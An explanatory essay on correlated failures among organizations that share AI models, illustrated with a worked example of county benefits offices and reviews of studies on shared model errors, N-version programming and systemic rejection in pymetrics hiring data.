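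### Why no office can find ρ in its own records

Correlation doesn't change how often County A fails. About 1% of the months in its log will contain a failure whether the 100 offices fail independently or always together, so County A could never tell which is happening from its own records, even if it kept them perfectly forever.

The state has the same difficulty if it collects nothing but the offices' failure rates. For two offices with failure probabilities p_A and p_B, the chance that both fail can be anywhere in the range

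max(0, p_A + p_B − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p_A, p_B).

With both at 1%, that means anything from 0 to 1%. For all 100 offices at 1% each, the individual figures allow the following:

- The chance of at least one failure in a month can be anywhere from 1% to 100%.
- The chance of 10 or more failures can be anywhere from 0 to 10%.
- The chance that all 100 fail can be anywhere from 0 to 1%.

These limits can be reached. If the counties took turns, with exactly one failure every month, there would be a failure in 100% of months and never two at once. The correlation would be −1/99, the lowest possible for 100 offices. If exactly ten offices failed together in one month out of ten, with failures spread evenly across the counties, the chance of 10 or more would reach 10%. A shared model is unlikely to make counties take turns, so the lower limits are mostly of theoretical interest. The upper limits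 are more worrying, because all 100 assessments could be correct while ten offices fail together more than once a year.

An office can learn from tracing a failure to its cause, such as how the model reads pay stubs. But it waits more than eight years on average for a failure, and if β is 0.1, nine out of ten failures are local.

To estimate ρ from failures, somebody has to put several organizations' records side by side and see whether the bad months line up. The calculation is easy once the joint records exist. Compare the observed variance of the total with the variance it would have under independence. The ratio is the design effect, and

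ρ = (design effect − 1) / (N − 1).

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) measures the correlation between five language models that vote on software packages. If the votes were independent, the number of positive votes per package would have a variance of about 0.38. The observed variance was 1.17, about 3.1 times as much. This gives a ρ of about 0.52 and an effective number of 1.6 models out of five, neither of which could be calculated from a single model's votes.

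This correlation is between answers, though, and models may agree because they are right. Some packages really are relevant to cryptography, and five accurate models would all vote for them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) addresses a similar problem that arises when one model judges the same item repeatedly. An accurate model shows a large design effect if the calculation mixes items that deserve a yes with items that deserve a no, so the paper calculates the effect separately for each group. For the same reason, counties need to compare confirmed failures rather than monthly rejection rates, which might rise everywhere because wages rose everywhere.

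### Two clean years at 100 offices

Suppose all 100 offices have used the system for 24 months and none has had a serious failure. The vendor multiplies 100 by 24 and advertises 2,400 office-months of safe operation. What does this record show?

A standard way to answer is to find the highest monthly failure probability that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record. For n independent trials without a failure, this 95% upper bound is

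1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With n = 2,400, the bound is about 0.125% a month, far lower than the 1% in the offices' assessments. This way of counting is fair for local causes, as it was with the 99 counties' clean records. If every office had an independent 1% risk, the chance of 2,400 clean office-months would be about 3 in 100 billion.

A shared failure had far fewer chances to occur. In the example, it hits either all the offices in a given month or none of them, so 24 months at 100 offices are only 24 trials. With n = 24, the upper bound on the shared risk is about 12% a month, more than 90 times the vendor's figure. Even if the shared model had a 1% chance every month of bringing down all 100 offices, the chance of two years without such a failure would be 79%.

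Adding more customers lowers only the bound on local failures. If 1,000 offices had used the system for the same two years, that bound would fall to about 0.0125%, while the bound on the shared cause would stay at 12%. Only more time without a failure, or tests designed to provoke the shared fault, can lower the bound on the shared cause. It would take about 25 years without a failure to get it below 1% a month, and 200 years to reach the 0.125% that the vendor's multiplication seemed to show after two years.

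The vendor's optimism would be justified if the state knew that β was 0.1. The shared risk would then be only about a ninth of the local risk, and because the clean record caps the local risk at about 0.125%, it would cap the shared risk at roughly 0.014%. But the record can't support that assumption about β. If 24 months pass without a failure, there are no failures to compare across organizations, and the data fit a β of 0.01 about as well as a β of 0.9.

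Counting 24 trials suits a cause that arrives at a particular time, such as a bad update. It can be too few for a fault that depends on the input, because 100 counties try the model on more kinds of claims than one county does. The right number for that kind of fault is between 24 and 2,400. The state could narrow the range better by checking which payroll formats had come up than by counting how many offices had been open.

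### When failing together is worse

Whether this should worry the state depends on how the total harm, H(K), grows with K, the number of offices that fail at once.

Sometimes harm is proportional to K. Suppose each failure leads to $40,000 in overpaid benefits that the state has to repay, and the state can easily absorb even the largest bill. Then H(K) = $40,000 × K, and the expected cost is $40,000 a month in every column of the table. Correlation makes the bills vary more from month to month, with a $4 million bill if all 100 offices fail, but the state pays the same amount on average. Buying different models for different counties to prevent this particular harm would waste money.

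Correlation raises the expected harm when the state can help only a limited number of offices recover. In the earlier example, a failure causes 600 household-weeks without benefits if the office gets help and 3,000 if it doesn't. If the state can help five offices a month and offices fail independently, more than five almost never fail at once, so the expected harm is about 601 household-weeks a month. It rises to about 830 when a tenth of the risk is shared and to 2,880 when all of it is. The expected number of failures is 1 in each case, and the extra harm comes entirely from months in which more than five offices fail.

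Insurers face an extreme version of this. An insurer that covers all 100 offices for $1 million per failure can expect to pay out $1 million a month. A $20 million reserve would practically never run out if the failures were independent, but one shared failure would bring $100 million in claims, bankrupt the insurer, and leave most of the counties unpaid. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and Trout and colleagues list dependence on a handful of model providers among its sources. They also point out that one provider's customers won't necessarily all fail together, because providers maintain several model families, which fail in different ways.

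In other cases it is better for offices to fail together. Suppose the state must send the federal government a monthly report that needs sound data from every county, so a single failed office delays it. One failure then does as much harm as 100. If the offices fail independently, at least one fails in 63% of months, so the report is usually late. If they always fail together, it is late in 1% of months. A shared model would help the state by concentrating failures in fewer months.

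*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* lists shared repairs among the benefits of a common model. They can reduce the expected repair work because engineers have to find a shared fault only once. Suppose finding a fault takes 20 days and installing the fix takes one more day at each office. If the offices fail independently, with an average of one failure a month and a different cause each time, engineers can expect to spend 21 days a month on repairs. If all 100 offices instead fail together, with a 1% chance each month, the expected work is 1% × (20 + 100), or 1.2 days a month.

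## How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers need joint records to estimate the correlation between offices. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with known answers, are a convenient source. When hundreds of models answer the same questions, anyone can check which questions more than one model gets wrong. Researchers can compare computer programs in much the same way by running many of them on the same inputs.

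Researchers have repeatedly found that models share errors more often than independence would predict, even when different companies built them. How much more often depends on the task and the measure of agreement. None of the figures can simply be used as the ρ for the 100 benefits offices.

### Two deployments of the same model

County A and County B may see different mistakes even if they run the same model. Their claims differ, and their local data may too. One county may have fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on its own examples. Language models also usually pick each word partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

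Chance breaks up only some of the shared errors. Let w(x) be the probability that the model gets claim x wrong on any one attempt. If both counties process a claim like x, they both get it wrong with probability w(x)². The average over all claims, written E, is

E[w²] = (E[w])² + Var(w),

where Var(w) measures how much the probability of error varies from claim to claim. Suppose the model is wrong 1% of the time. If every claim carries the same 1% risk, the variance is zero, and both counties err on 0.01% of claims. But if the model always misreads one payroll company's pay stubs, which make up 1% of claims, and never errs on anything else, both counties err on 1% of claims. That is a hundred times as often, with the same error rate.

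Models seem to repeat many of their errors. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) sampled twelve models repeatedly on 224 programming problems. Programs from the same model looked more alike than programs from different models and were more likely to fail the same tests. Changing the style of the request, for example by asking for an unconventional solution, had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed.

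Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for links between a model's errors on different questions. Ali detected no links when answers were drawn independently, but found them when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number used to start the random number generator) or a set of worked examples in the prompt. So an unlucky draw on a claim in County A shouldn't affect a different claim in County B, unless the counties share something besides the model, such as a seed or worked examples. Both counties could still misread the same kind of pay stub.

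Local data can help if it is relevant to the error. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained eight statistical models to predict California house prices and withheld a different piece of information from each. All eight had moderately to strongly correlated errors. The correlation was strongest among models that lacked something unimportant, such as the age of the housing, because they all still had the location and income data that mattered most for the predictions. By the same logic, a county might catch the pay-stub error if it also gives its system state wage records, but would not if it adds only the claimant's preferred language.

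The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues proposed that decision makers who share components will produce more similar outcomes, so that the same people lose out everywhere. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably had this effect, but sharing a foundation model across different tasks did so only sometimes, depending on how they adapted the model to each task. The models they used were much weaker than today's, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

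Li and colleagues later fine-tuned eight language models on each of four tasks. Models that did badly at judging the sentiment of financial news also tended to do badly at detecting emotions in tweets, but the link to sorting news by topic was weaker. The experiment shows that a weak foundation model can make the systems built on it less accurate. It doesn't show that those systems fail on the same cases, because the researchers compared average error rates, and two systems that are each wrong 10% of the time may be wrong about different cases.

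### Different models, the same wrong answers

The broadest evidence on different models comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which covers over 350 models. The study measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

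Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more. But more accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity still rose with accuracy after they corrected for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

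Buying two excellent models may therefore provide less independence than a buyer hopes, but part of the pattern may have a less worrying explanation. Some questions have one very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, the best models may all give the correct answer, and researchers will count this as a shared error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers on a set of 46 graduate-level science questions, and lists flawed questions as one possible reason. The sample was tiny, and the excess agreement was not statistically significant. Goel and colleagues found that question difficulty explained little of their trend, but this doesn't rule out flawed questions as a cause, because a question can be hard without being flawed.

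Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* uses a measure that corrects for tempting answers. Suppose a claim is complete and eligible, and the three wrong labels are "over income", "missing a document" and "wrong county". Two models each read it five times:

- Model 1 answers "over income" three times and is right twice.
- Model 2 answers "over income" twice and "missing a document" once, and is right twice.

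There are 25 ways to pair an attempt by Model 1 with an attempt by Model 2. Both attempts are right in 2 × 2 = 4 pairs, which leaves 21 with at least one error. Both answers are "over income" in 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. The raw agreement is therefore 6/21, or 0.29.

Now compare this with chance. Each model is wrong 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.36/0.84, or 43%, of the pairs with at least one error. They would then pick the same wrong label with some probability h, which Tieman and Markou estimate from the wrong answers that all the other models gave to that question. The expected agreement is 0.43 × h, and the corrected measure is

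κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the other models spread their errors evenly over the three wrong labels, h is 1/3, the expected agreement is 0.14, and κ is 0.17, so the two models are more alike than chance predicts. If most other models also wrongly choose "over income" and h is 0.8, the expected agreement is 0.34 and κ is −0.09, so the two models are slightly less alike than expected. By Kim and colleagues' measure, the two models agree in six of the nine pairs in which both are wrong, or 67%, regardless of the other models' errors.

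I would be a mistake to treat κ as simply the better number.

The correction helps a county choose a second model because it shows which models differ from most others. But a family that two systems wrongly reject loses its food money whether the wrong label is unusual or one that nearly every model tends to choose. Correcting for common wrong labels therefore leaves out some of the risk the state needs to count.

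Tieman and Markou tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. They also measured how similar the models' ordinary writing was by checking how much better a file compressor worked on two models' answers together than separately. Pairs whose writing shared the most patterns had an average κ of 0.167, while those that shared the fewest had 0.086. The link between shared patterns and κ held on average after they allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning. A buyer could in principle use the compression measure to look for a partner model without access to its internals, but Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing a model this way improves a real system.

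High correlations can also come from how error is calculated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 already-settled forecasting questions. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so the same outcome was subtracted from all three forecasts on a question. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Some answers may have leaked into the models' training data, so Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which all three were confident and right. The average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78.

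Spiro concludes that the three models act like a single oracle with some noise. But imagine two forecasters who know nothing and independently pick a random number between 0 and 1 for every question. If half the outcomes are yes, each forecast has a variance of 1/12 and the outcome has a variance of 1/4, so the correlation between their errors is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

Both forecasters' estimates are too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no, and this alone produces a correlation as high as the 0.77 Spiro found. The comparison isn't exact, because the models did far better than random guessing, but it shows that the correlation doesn't measure how much of their reasoning the models share. A more informative result is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

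### Does adding a different model help?

Engineers asked a similar question about software long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If there are three versions and they fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at once.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Without communicating with each other, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures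 were independent. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of those 48, 27 never failed on the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed on the same input about 115 times, but this happened 429 times.

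One mistake was especially common. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so it needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be enormous when the points lie almost in a line. This mistake appeared across languages and across most of the agents. Ron and colleagues also found ambiguities in the specification, which would remain whichever model was used.

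Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. The benefit seems smaller once the averages are broken down. One program failed 10,469 times, accounting for more than half of all the individual failures, while the other 47 averaged about 173. The groups that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs on average, close to the 419 on which programs in each language failed together. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but did little when two of the three made the same geometry mistake.

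Nogueira and colleagues measured how much of the theoretical benefit survives. They first discarded programs that failed three basic tests. A single remaining program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five raised this to 91%. To judge the gain, they calculated

effectiveness = (actual gain from voting) / (gain if failures were independent).

Effectiveness was 0.44 for five programs from different models, which would have succeeded roughly 95% of the time if their failures had been independent. Effectiveness was only 0.24 for five programs from the same model. Adding a different model therefore helped more than another attempt by the same one, but the failures were still not independent. The pair of models with the least similar failures had an effectiveness of 0.69.

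Even so, no pair beat the best model on its own. The most reliable pair solved 97% of problems, while its stronger member, GPT-OSS, solved 98% alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that the best model answered 90.5% of legal questions correctly. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on only 84.3%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Shared errors are probably only part of the reason the vote did worse, because weaker models can outvote a strong one even when their errors are independent.

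How often two models make the same mistakes depends heavily on which models are paired. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compares AI judges that decide which of two answers is better. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as two Gemini models from one provider. When a leading model was paired with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the correlation was 0.07. The open-weight judges were less accurate, so a buyer would give up some accuracy for more independent judgments. On another dataset, this difference was less consistent.

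Nogueira and colleagues' results also suggest that better models don't always fail more alike. In their experiment, the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, apparently because they avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared. In one problem, four models produced 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time, and the strongest models produced none. The tasks may explain why these results differ from Kim and colleagues'. Kim and colleagues counted which wrong option a model chose, while Nogueira and colleagues counted which tests a program failed, and they left out the largest models. A county can't tell whether two strong models will fail together without testing them on claims.

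No voting rule can produce the right answer if every model gets a claim wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) estimates how often this happens in a study of 67 models. Every model failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, but each of 130 science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models compared. The rate at which all models fail together cannot be calculated from correlations between pairs, so low correlations do not guarantee that at least one model in a larger group will be right.

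A state could also give one model to 50 counties and another to the other 50, instead of having several models check the same case. Suppose each model has a 0.1% chance each month of a fault that stops all its counties. With one model serving all 100 counties, the chance that they all fail is 0.1%. With two models, it falls to 0.0001% if the faults are independent, but only to 0.06% if a fault in one model has a 60% chance of also being in the other. In that second case, the chance that at least 50 counties fail rises from 0.1% to 0.14%, because either model can fail. Whether the state benefits from the split depends on whether it could cope with 50 counties failing.

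### Why separately built models resemble each other

Some shared errors don't require the models to be alike at all. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula from the software reliability literature to show why. Let b(x) and t(x) be the probabilities that two systems fail on input x. If chance affects each system separately, then

P(both fail) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one system also tend to be hard for the other. Suppose 90% of claims are easy and two models each get 1% of them wrong. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because of blurred scans, and each model gets 41% of those wrong. Both models have an overall error rate of 5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of claims. The actual figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or about 1.7%, nearly seven times as high.

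Similar training can make it worse, and researchers usually propose three reasons.

Developers train most large models on much the same public web. If web pages rarely explain the year-to-date column on a pay stub, several models may learn to misread it. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four model families' answers to questions about 300 writing systems departed from the known facts in nearly the same ways. The paper attributes this to web text, which it describes as almost the only thing the four have in common. That is plausible, but similar later training may also have contributed.

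**Similar post-training.** After learning from text, a model usually goes through further training to follow instructions and give answers that people like. If every developer's raters prefer confident answers, every model may learn to label a doubtful claim instead of flagging it. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models with instruction training, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

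Developers often train one model on answers from a stronger one, a method called distillation, and the new model can pick up the stronger model's errors along with its skills. Outsiders may not know when this has happened. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and they knew of no public statement connecting the two. Distillation or a shared underlying model could explain the match.

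Nobody has cleanly separated these causes. Spiro suggests that shared data, similar post-training and similar architecture may explain the forecasting results, but tests none of these explanations. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, features such as company, architecture and accuracy explained about a third to three-fifths of the variation in agreement. A county can rule out few of the possible causes by choosing a model with a different brand name.

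### From benchmark errors to workplace failures

The 60% figure is easy to misuse. It is the probability that two models give the same wrong answer when both are already wrong, and it does not include how often both are wrong. Suppose two models each err on 5% of claims and agree on 60% of their joint errors. The results could be very different:

| How the errors overlap | Both wrong | Both give the same wrong answer |
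|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 0.25% of claims | 0.15% |
| Some claims are hard for both, as above | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Completely | 5% | 3% |

If two models give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, they could share an error on one claim in 670 or one in 33, depending on how often both are wrong. Shared errors can even become less common as this agreement rate rises. Suppose two older models are both wrong on 15% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, so they share errors on 7.5% of questions. If two newer models are both wrong on only 6% and give the same wrong answer on 80% of those, they share errors on 4.8%. Better models could therefore be safer overall even though their mistakes tend to be more similar.

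Many workplace decisions have only two possible answers. If the correct decision is to approve a claim and two systems both get it wrong, they must both have rejected it. The rate at which the two systems agree when both are wrong is therefore 100% by definition, so the state learns nothing from it and needs to know how often both are wrong.

A shared wrong answer leads to a serious failure only if both offices receive enough of the troublesome claims in the same month to do serious harm, and the caseworkers miss the errors. Differences between counties, such as a second reader in one of them, can make failures less correlated than the benchmark errors behind them. Caseworkers who trust the same confident label could make failures more correlated.

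Unusual inputs deserve particular attention because a rare failure is likely to start there. Nogueira and colleagues tested edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, separately from ordinary ones. Their score for overlapping failures, where 0 means independence, was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Part of the increase comes from the formula, which gives higher scores when there are more tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases. Converted to ordinary correlations, the scores are closer, at roughly 0.68 and 0.77. Failures still overlapped somewhat more on the unusual inputs, so an average over routine claims could understate the correlation on unusual ones.

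Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to office work. Measured against human ratings, the models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65. As in the forecasting study, part of this correlation may come from how the errors were calculated. If the human rater misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly would appear to make the same error.

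They then used the ratings to simulate a job market with 20 firms, each of which picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that model rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if every firm had ranked applicants at random. These rejections were not necessarily all mistakes, because the firms all used the same job description and some applicants may have been a poor fit for it.

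## A field test of independence in hiring

Unlike Kim and colleagues, who simulated a job market, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied a real one in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They used records from pymetrics, a company that sells hiring tests. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics screened every application, and each applicant keeps the same ID across employers.

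The state would need a similar joint record from its 100 benefits offices to estimate ρ. But the events in the hiring record are rejections, which aren't necessarily mistakes.

### What the employers share

Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications get no recommendation, and Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections.

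Forty-two of the models served more than one company, and 142 pairs of companies had at least one model in common. If two positions use the same model, someone who applies to both gets the same score twice. But very few people applied to two companies that shared a model, so shared models can't explain most of any correlation.

The games are one likely source. Twelve of them are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days. Someone who plays badly because of a migraine carries those results into every application to a pymetrics employer for most of a year. Two employers with different models could both reject that person because of the migraine.

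### What independent decisions would give

Suppose Ana applies to three positions that reject 40%, 50% and 30% of their applicants. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all three reject her is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6%. Three strangers who each applied to one of the positions would have the same chance of all failing. In general, if position j recommends a share s_j of its applicants, then

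P(all k positions reject) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k).

Bommasani and colleagues calculate this for each applicant from the positions that person chose, then average it over everyone who applied to the same number of positions. They compare this baseline with the actual rate of systemic rejection, meaning rejection from every position a person applied to.

Systemic rejection affected 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average rate, systemic rejection would have affected about 3% and 0.02%. The study's baseline differs somewhat from these estimates because some positions are stricter than others. But the observed rate was above that baseline for every number of applications, by far more than chance could explain.

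The 4% figure is striking, but only 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions, so it represents about 21 people. The 10% figure is more reliable because 35,712 people applied to four positions, and about 3,600 of them got no recommendation. Most applicants (84%) applied only once, so their results provide no evidence about correlation.

### Shared screening or weaker applicants?

An excess over the baseline doesn't prove that shared screening caused it. Even employers with nothing in common tend to reject the same weak applicants, just as unrelated models tend to get the same hard claims wrong.

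Suppose ten employers use ten unrelated tests. A fifth of the applicants are poorly qualified and face a 74% chance of rejection at each employer, while the rest face 34%. The average rejection rate is 42%, close to the pymetrics figure. About 7% of people who applied to four employers would get only rejections, as would about 1% of those who applied to ten. The 1% figure is nearly 60 times what the baseline predicts, even though the employers share no test.

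Bommasani and colleagues have no separate measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models pick good employees, so they can't tell how many of those 21 people would have done the jobs well. Bana told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that the paper has "no causal evidence". The team's own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), describes the tools less carefully, as shutting the same people out of jobs everywhere they apply.

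Bana also advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage regardless of their scores, and see how they fare. An employer that did this would learn how many of its rejections were mistakes.

To check whether the excess is unusual, the team applied the same calculation to an earlier experiment. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies and recorded which ones got a reply. The results were close to what independent decisions would produce. If employers decided independently, 57.7% of applicants with two applications would hear from neither employer, and the actual figure was 58.2%. For applicants with 15 applications, 1.6% would hear from none, and 1.9% actually did.

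The contrast is weaker than it looks. Kline and colleagues invented their applicants, gave all of them relevant work experience and assigned their other characteristics at random, so few would have been consistently weak. If an employer required a personality test, the researchers submitted answers that would pass, which removes much of the stage at which pymetrics screens applicants. The comparison's "applicants" aren't quite single people either, because Bommasani and colleagues assembled them afterwards from résumés that matched on name, race, age group and several other traits. A fairer comparison would put the same real people through several unrelated vendors' tests, which neither study did.

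Applicants' choices could also explain some of the pattern. Someone who applies only to investment banks is screened by models trained on investment bankers, so ten rejections may just mean that this person would make a poor banker.

Software makes it possible to check this, because a model can score people who never applied for the job. The team picked 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run them through 495 models, which produced usable results for 939. Each of the 939 was recommended by at least 52 models, so nobody in the sample was rejected by every model. By the same upper bound that applied to the vendor's clean record, though, up to about 0.3% of all applicants, or more than 10,000 people, could still be rejected by every model.

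No one applies to 495 jobs, so the team also ran a more realistic test. It gave each person a wider set of models by including any that had assessed at least one of the same applicants as a model the person had actually faced. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. When the team drew models at random from these sets, it took 25 applications for the rate of systemic rejection to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

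People who applied more widely would therefore still have faced correlated rejections. Some of the correlation probably comes from the shared games and stored results, but a person can also be a poor fit for many kinds of job, and the study can't show how much each contributes.

### What one employer sees, and what an average hides

An employer that uses pymetrics can't tell from its own rejection rate whether the other 155 employers reject the same people, just as County A can't find ρ in its own log. The employer would need the other employers' records, linked by applicant, and only pymetrics had those.

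Regulators would struggle too. Large US employers send the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission yearly reports on their workforce, but the data are aggregated and anonymous, so nobody can follow an applicant from one company to another. Regulators can't use market share as a proxy either, because one vendor's models may differ a good deal from each other, and models from different vendors may reject the same people.

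A vendor that has all the records can still miss a problem if it averages them across positions. Under US guidelines, a hiring procedure may have an adverse impact on a racial group if its selection rate for that group is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Pymetrics's researchers had earlier pooled the results from all positions and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. The new data look similar when pooled. Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

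However, the guidelines apply to each job separately. Among positions with enough data, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and about 15%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Pymetrics's owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

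Invented numbers show how the average can hide this. Suppose equal numbers of people apply for warehouse and finance jobs:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 75% | 60% | 1.25 |
| Finance | 35% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Both together | 55% | 55% | 1.00 |

The finance model clearly fails the four-fifths test, but the pooled figures are equal. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, and Bommasani and colleagues interpret the city's guidance to mean that auditors should merge data from different positions and even different employers.

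An auditor therefore has to link each person's results across employers to find systemic rejection, but analyze each position separately to find adverse impact. A single average across all of a vendor's customers can't reveal either. Similarly, in the benefits example, a low average error rate across 100 counties could hide one county where the largest employer uses the troublesome pay stubs.

### Recommendations, games and language models

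How bad systemic rejection is depends heavily on what employers do with people whom pymetrics does not recommend. The study treats them as rejected because a position gets 2,404 applications on average, far too many for anyone to read. That seems reasonable, but Bommasani and colleagues cite research on smaller applicant pools in which recruiters shortlisted 18% to 31% of people from the bottom half of the ranking. If recruiters at each employer independently shortlisted even 18% of the people pymetrics had not recommended, someone not recommended to any of ten employers would have an 86% chance of being shortlisted by at least one. On the other hand, a recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter, who may well reject it.

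The 4% and the 25 applications also come from models that score games, so they don't carry over to language models that read résumés. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) ran a test closer to hiring, using ten fairly small open-weight models from ten developers. They gave each model a job vacancy and two made-up candidates and had it choose one to interview, repeating this 20 times for each version of the pair. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. If each model's preference had been an independent coin flip, this would have happened to about 1% of candidates. The actual rate was 5.6% for the models before post-training and 17.3% afterwards.

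Much of this agreement may be on the right answer. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the increase to closer agreement on qualifications such as skills and degrees. But they also varied the names and graduation dates on otherwise identical profiles. After post-training, the models systematically excluded 20.1% of the versions over 40 and 14.5% of the younger ones. Qualifications can't explain that gap, because they were the same in both groups. This is cleaner evidence of a shared bias than the pymetrics records can provide, although the candidates were not real.

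### If the number of jobs is fixed

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people go unhired whether or not firms share an algorithm. This limits the harm from correlated rejections in hiring.

If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate ends up without a job whether or not the firms use the same ranking. With a shared ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up, whom the first turned down. Different rankings may change who gets hired. But Hedden and Raghavan note that independent algorithms will leave fewer people out if firms hire everybody who scores above a fixed threshold. This assumes that firms create more jobs when their algorithms differ, and there is little reason to expect that.

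They also doubt that passing a first screen is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job. It might bring some confidence or interview practice, but they think the important question is who gets hired.

This is a strong objection to the idea that shared algorithms raise unemployment. The pymetrics study doesn't test that idea, because it has no data on who got hired. But the objection doesn't undermine the correlation itself. Pymetrics recommends everyone who scores above 0.5, however many that is, so its recommendations fit the threshold exception even if the jobs themselves don't. Of the people who submitted four applications, 10% got no recommendation, which is still far more than if the decisions were independent.

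It also leaves open who goes without a job. If the applicant with the migraine misses out on ten jobs, ten other people may get them and total employment is unchanged, but the same measurement error has counted against one person ten times. Hedden and Raghavan reply to a version of this worry that a decent shared algorithm would update its rankings as people gain experience, and that separate algorithms could also leave the same people jobless year after year. Both points are fair over a whole career, but they are less comforting to someone looking for work this spring, whose game results pymetrics will keep until next winter.

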